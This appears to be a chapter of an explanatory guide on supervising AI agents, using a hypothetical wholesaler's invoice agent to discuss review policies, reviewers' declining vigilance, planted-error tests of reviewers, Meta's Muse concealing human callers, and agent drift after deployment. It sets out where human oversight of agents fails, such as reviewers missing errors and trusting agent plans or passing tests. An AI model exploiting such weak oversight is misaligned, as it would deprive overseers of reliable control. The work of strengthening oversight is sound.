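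A target of 76% still allows almost one wrong answer in four, and about one in six of the Sonnet 5 answers that nobody reviewed was wrong. At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of its cases. The method also counts all errors equally unless the organisation adds a separate limit on severe ones, as the wholesaler would have to do for fraud.

The largest gap in the study is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. When they assumed 80%, the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53% to 76%. They also calculated that, to qualify at the 76% target, Sonnet 5 needed at least 68% of reviewed cases to end up right and GPT-5.4 needed 81%. An organisation can check whether its own reviewers meet such a minimum.

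The wholesaler can use the same method without asking its agent for confidence scores, because a policy can use any information the company has before it decides whether to review. The size of the invoice and the age of the supplier's account may predict errors better than the agent's confidence scores do.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

A reviewer who catches 70% of errors in her first week may catch fewer in her sixth month. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually weakens the attention and skill needed to supervise them.

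The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. In the reviewer example, the reviewer finds an error in about one of every ten outputs when the agent is 90% accurate. When it is 99% accurate, she has to read about a hundred to find one, and she learns from the rest that approving is safe.

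Mitchell and colleagues draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Research on automation from 1995 found that people who passively monitor a system lose track of what it is doing and struggle to take over.
- An observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies raised concerns that their own skills had declined.
- A 2026 study of developers supervising coding agents found that they treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct.
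- Early evidence from brain recordings suggests weaker connectivity in people who write essays with a language model.

The study of developers is the most relevant because it looked at people supervising agents. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed their tests. The essay study is much weaker evidence, because writing with a chatbot differs from checking an agent's work. Together, these studies make it likely that reviewers get worse, but they don't show how quickly. Chatrath and colleagues also cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Reviewers therefore probably spoil some correct work as well as miss errors.

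One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these help, but point out that users rarely read them closely and that the explanations can be wrong.

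Mitchell and colleagues also claim that testing before deployment can't cover everything an agent might do, because developers build agents to choose their own steps and nobody can list every sequence in advance. This is true, but a test can be useful without covering every sequence. The wholesaler's test on 500 random invoices gave a good estimate of how often its agent makes serious errors on that kind of work, whatever steps it takes. Such a test can't find very rare failures or predict how the agent will behave when the work changes. The paper concludes that people have to watch agents as they run. But if watching agents wears people out, it can't be the only protection, and limits built into the software become more important.

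### Testing the reviewers

Planted errors are the most useful of the paper's remedies for deciding how much supervision to keep. The company adds known mistakes to the agent's output, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before they take effect. Airport security uses a similar method, showing baggage screeners images of threats that aren't in the bags.

Suppose the wholesaler's clerks review 3,700 entries in a month and find 20 serious errors. That is 0.54% of entries, well below the limit of 1%, but the clerks also caught only 21 of 30 planted errors, or 70%. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, the agent made about 29 serious errors and the clerks missed about nine, so the true error rate is about 0.8%. With only 30 planted errors, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%, which puts the agent's error rate between roughly 0.6%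 and 1.0%. The measured catch rate of 70% is below the 80% that the company set for this stage, so the company keeps reviewing every entry.

Other remedies are cheaper. The company can rotate clerks between reviewing invoices and entering them themselves, which gives them a rest and keeps up their skill. It can have them write down their own answer before they see the agent's. It can also watch for falling review times while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge staff. Clerks who know the company times them may also leave each invoice open longer.

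### Human callers behind Meta's Muse

The people who make up for an agent's failures sometimes work for its supplier, and the customer may not know about them. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, shop, book travel and phone US businesses, for example to book a haircut. Meta then had human contractors make some of the calls in a trial covering half of its employees, according to *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on internal company posts.

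The trial was a response to failed calls. One employee said that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI. A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers raised the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests, but she did not give the AI's lower rate. She also admitted that starting without proper disclosure was "a miss", and said that Meta had rolled the feature back for now.

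Employees could opt out, but some testers did not know beforehand that a person would make their call, according to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI*, citing 404 Media. Employees worried that contractors would hear private information. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes a warning that coverage could suggest Meta's "AI is not good enough so they still need humans". Meta told Reuters that employee feedback had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that it would release the feature only with proper disclosures. In November, Meta opened Muse's calls to paying subscribers, according to Bell (2026) in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*.

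Hidden human help inflates test results as well as demonstrations, and the supplier can later withdraw it. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the calls it makes, human callers complete 96% of theirs, and each makes half of the calls. A customer who tests the service will measure a success rate of 83%, but the rate will fall to 70% if the supplier saves money by having the agent make every call.

Using people as a fallback for an AI can be a sensible way to run a service. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, recalls that Google designed Duplex, an earlier phone-calling system, to signal a human operator when it recognised that it could not complete a call. In 2019 about a quarter of its calls began with a person, and a person had to step in on 15% of the others, so people took part in about 36% of calls. A buyer who knows these figures can judge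 what the AI does on its own and who will hear the conversation. The wholesaler should ask its supplier whether people do any of the agent's work, and have the log show which entries people made.

### How an agent that passed can get worse

An agent can fail months after a successful test even if nobody has deliberately changed it. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. Legal staff with no training in software reliability had built it, and it had begun to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, nobody could answer.

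Levy and Berger's case shows how such a failure could go unnoticed. The agent depended on a model, data sources, permissions and other software, and other people could change any of these. To its users, though, it looked like a spreadsheet, which stays the same until someone edits it. Levy and Berger don't report that the agent failed, so the case can't show how common such failures are.

The wholesaler's agent has the same weakness. The agent's supplier might replace the model with one that handles credit notes differently. An update to the accounting software might rename the field for the payment date. The copy of the purchase orders that the agent searches might stop updating, so that the agent matches new invoices against old prices. The agent's access to one warehouse's delivery records might expire. In several of these cases, the agent would keep producing entries that look normal,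 without an error message.

A newer model is not necessarily a safer one either, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What should trigger a retest

Not every change requires a full test. Chatrath and colleagues sort changes by how much of the old evidence still applies, and Levy and Berger also consider failures in the systems around the agent. The table applies their advice to the wholesaler.

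| What changes | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The reliability target, the cost of review or the clerks' catch rate | Recalculates which entries to review, using saved results |
| The acceptance standard | Grades the saved runs again, if they contain everything the new standard needs |
| The model, scaffold, instructions, tools or permissions | Runs the agent on new held-out invoices |
| The kind of work, such as imports from a new country | Draws held-out invoices of the new kind and tests the agent on them |
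| A data source is missing or out of date, or a permission has expired | Stops the agent, repairs the fault and checks that it works |
| The person responsible for the agent leaves | Names a successor before the agent continues |

Some of these changes happen without anyone telling the company, so it also needs regular checks. Levy and Berger recommend writing down the minimum conditions for the agent to operate, such as being able to reach every source and return every required field. They also recommend testing these conditions on a schedule and after any known change. They built an AI auditor that does this kind of assessment, and its findings matched the expected ones in all six test scenarios. However, they wrote the scenarios themselves, and they acknowledge that the auditor can degrade in the same ways as the agents it checks. The simplest checks, such as whether a file has been updated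 today, don't need a language model.

The wholesaler also runs the agent on the same 60 old invoices every week. If a change makes it fail on 5% of invoices it used to get right, this check has about a 95% chance of showing at least one new failure. If the change affects only 1%, the chance is about 45%, so the company still needs its monthly sample. The weekly check can't replace a retest on new invoices, because the people configuring the agent will soon know these 60 well.

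If the supplier replaces the model every two months, the company has to run six retests a year. If each takes 55 hours, as the last one did, that is 330 hours a year, still far less than the time the agent saves. The company can run fewer retests by staying on one version for as long as the supplier allows, and it can run each new version in shadow alongside the old one before switching.

When a check fails, the clerks go back to approving every entry. That takes about 123 hours a month, compared with perhaps seven hours for checking a sample of 200, so the company must keep enough clerks who can do the full job even while they are only checking samples.
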